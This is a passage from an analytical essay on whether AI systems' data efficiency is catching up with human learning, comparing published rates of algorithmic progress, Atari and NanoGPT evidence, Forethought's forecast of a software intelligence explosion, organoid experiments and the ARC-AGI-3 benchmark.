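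The result is more sensitive to the rate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on Patel's website, cites Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64.

| Yearly gain | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 64 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
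| 1.5 times | 17 years | 34 years |

But the calculation is invalid, because the gap is in data, while these rates, like most published ones, measure how fast the computation needed for a given result is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result with two others, of about threefold and fourfold a year, both of which also concern computation or its cost.

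A small change to the Chinchilla formula shows how far apart the two rates can be. Let p be how much more effective each parameter has become, and d how much more effective each token has become:

L = E + A/(pN)ᵅ + B/(dD)ᵝ

Training takes 6ND operations. To keep the loss L the same, pN and dD have to stay the same, so N can shrink by a factor of p and D by a factor of d. Computation then falls by a factor of p × d. If we know only that computation fell sixfold, we know that p × d = 6, but not the values of p and d.

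| What improves in a year | Computation saved | Data saved | Time to close a thousandfold data gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 6 times | None | Never |
| Parameters and tokens equally | 6 times | 2.4 times | 7.7 years |
| Tokens only | 6 times | 6 times | 3.9 years |
| Tokens 12 times better, parameters half as good | 6 times | 12 times | 2.8 years |

Data efficiency can rise while computational efficiency falls. Mandal, Berman and colleagues matched a standard recipe that had 12.9 times as much text, but they made 960 passes through 100 million tokens, processing 96 billion tokens in total. That is about 74 times as many as in a single pass through the larger collection.

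### Direct estimates of data efficiency

Atari offers the most direct evidence. Dorner found that sample efficiency doubled every 11 or 18 months up to 2020, depending on the score that counted as success. Six years after DQN, EfficientZero got similar results with a five-hundredth of the play, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. It did so by using each step of play about 307 times instead of eight, so much of the gain came from extra computation. Progress may have slowed since then. According to the LessWrong essay, EfficientZero V2, from 2024, reached a median of 129% of the human score on the two-hour test, compared with 109% for the original in 2021.

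The evidence for language models is thinner. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as little time as possible. The essay estimates that the number of operations needed has fallen about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, the 2019 model whose smallest version is the contest's starting point. The rules fix the source of the text and allow about 124 million active parameters. If the model stays the same size, fewer operations mostly mean fewer tokens, so data efficiency should also have improved roughly 1.6-fold a year. But entrants compete on time and tune their methods to a single target, and the contest's founder warns that some of their tricks probably won't work in larger models.

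The same essay compares GPT-2 with copies that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained in 2024. The largest GPT-2 processed about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy's copy matched it on a test of everyday reasoning after fewer than 30 billion, and his copy of the smallest version matched the original after fewer than 10 billion. Over five years, those savings average about 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold a year.

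| Evidence | Yearly gain in data efficiency | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| DQN to EfficientZero | 2.8 times | 7 years |
| Dorner, lower threshold | 2.1 times | 9 years |
| Dorner, higher threshold | 1.6 times | 15 years |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 times | 15 years |
| Smallest GPT-2 and its copy | 1.6 times | 15 years |
| Largest GPT-2 and its copy | 1.3 times | 29 years |

Even the two GPT-2 rows may overstate the improvement in data efficiency. The original's 100 billion tokens were probably about ten passes through 10 billion tokens of text, while Karpathy's copies were generally trained on each text once. Counting only distinct text, the smallest copy may have used about as much as the original, and the largest up to three times as much. Karpathy also used text filtered for educational value, which may suit the test better. Whether data efficiency improved at all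 in this case depends on whether a repeated token counts as a new sample, which people also disagreed about in the case of EfficientZero.

Better text creates a different problem for the second step. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tried to separate the gains from better text and better algorithms. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. By 2025, better text had cut the computation needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected if the savings were independent.

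For a forecaster who thinks brains have a better algorithm, only the recipe's 3.7-fold gain is relevant, since nobody filters the world for a child the way engineers filter web pages. That gain amounts to 1.24-fold a year, and it is still a saving in computation. The researchers caution that their training runs were very small. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

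Patel and Forethought both say it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and insiders' impressions don't resolve this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of Gemini's leaders, says in The Transcript Desk's transcript that models are not much bigger than they were three or four years ago but can do far more, which suggests to him that they have a lot of unused capacity. The improvement could equally come from training on more and better text. The years in the table are therefore a reason to distrust short estimates based on the sixfold rate, but they are not a forecast.

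### Having AI find the algorithm

Forethought, a research organisation, expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware. This forecast doesn't extrapolate any of the trends above. The explosion would begin at about the time a company's AI systems could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could alone. Those systems would still need far more data than people to learn a new skill, but they would be fast, numerous and knowledgeable, and they could work on a better learning algorithm.

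The forecast depends heavily on the size of the gap. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and surroundings for four months, giving AI more than 300 years of experience of that job. A learner as efficient as a person would get several careers' worth of learning from those recordings, while one a thousand times less efficient would learn only as much as one person does in four months.

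A learning algorithm that AI discovers through digital tasks would also have to work on physical ones. Forethought argues that trained networks transfer badly to new areas but learning algorithms transfer well. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, the transformer began with text and now handles images and sound, and human brains evolved for hunting but can learn physics. These examples are famous because they transferred, so they are weak evidence of how often new algorithms transfer. EMPA learned new games about as fast as people, but its designers don't know whether its approach works outside games written in its own description language. Forethought's best answer is that companies can develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep only what transfers.

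Weak sample efficiency could also slow the search for more sample-efficient methods. Today's models understand transformers well because people have written millions of articles and programs about them. When an AI system invents a replacement, no comparable body of writing exists, so the next model may understand the new technique less well than the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It thinks companies can deal with the problem by having AI write many varied examples, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

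That estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. Forethought also names a more serious obstacle, which is that some algorithmic improvements work best in larger training runs. It classes this as a shortage of computation. If progress would be half as fast without growth in training runs, the explosion might never accelerate. Forethought's argument also works only if AI that learns inefficiently can solve the remaining research problems, and Patel leaves that question open.

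### Organoids and a barrier that fell

Experiments with organoids and cultured neurons add very little to any of these forecasts. We already know that brains can learn from little data, so a forecaster should ask whether a result would be more likely if far better algorithms exist but haven't been found. The organoids' brief improvement at balancing a pole could have happened whether or not the brain's learning rule is better than anything in AI, so it should barely change the forecaster's odds.

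It would matter more if an experiment revealed how the cells change their connections, and a program using the same rule beat good algorithms given the same inputs. That would directly support the second step. Someone who hopes to use the tissue itself as a computer would need to know how performance grows with the number of neurons and the length of training, and an organoid that forgets what it learned within an hour doesn't show that.

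Forecasters can be wrong to assume that an efficiency gap will last. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-6 Astra overtook the human baseline within six months.

Part of the early gap came from the standard harness, which discarded the models' reasoning after every move, so the first step was weaker than it looked.

The score was also poorly suited to the fourth step. Halving an agent's actions from ten times the human baseline to five would add only four points to its score on a level, while halving them from twice the baseline to parity would add 75. Scores below 1% in March could have come from models that were nowhere near human play or from models a few improvements away. A forecaster looking for a trend should have plotted the number of levels completed and the ratio of agent to human actions separately.

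Astra also didn't have to close the gap in training data to do this. Anyone who reasoned that models couldn't learn a new game in a few hundred moves because they need too much training data would have gone wrong at the third step, since the milestone didn't require efficient pretraining.

One efficiency gap failed to hold AI systems back, but others still might. Patel's robots have to collect experience in the physical world, where a wrong move can break something, whereas ARC-AGI-3's games don't advance until the player acts, so a model has unlimited time to think. A forecaster who expects the gap to hold robots back could name a household task that isn't in the training data, set the hours of practice and the help allowed, and say in advance what success rate would prove the forecast wrong.
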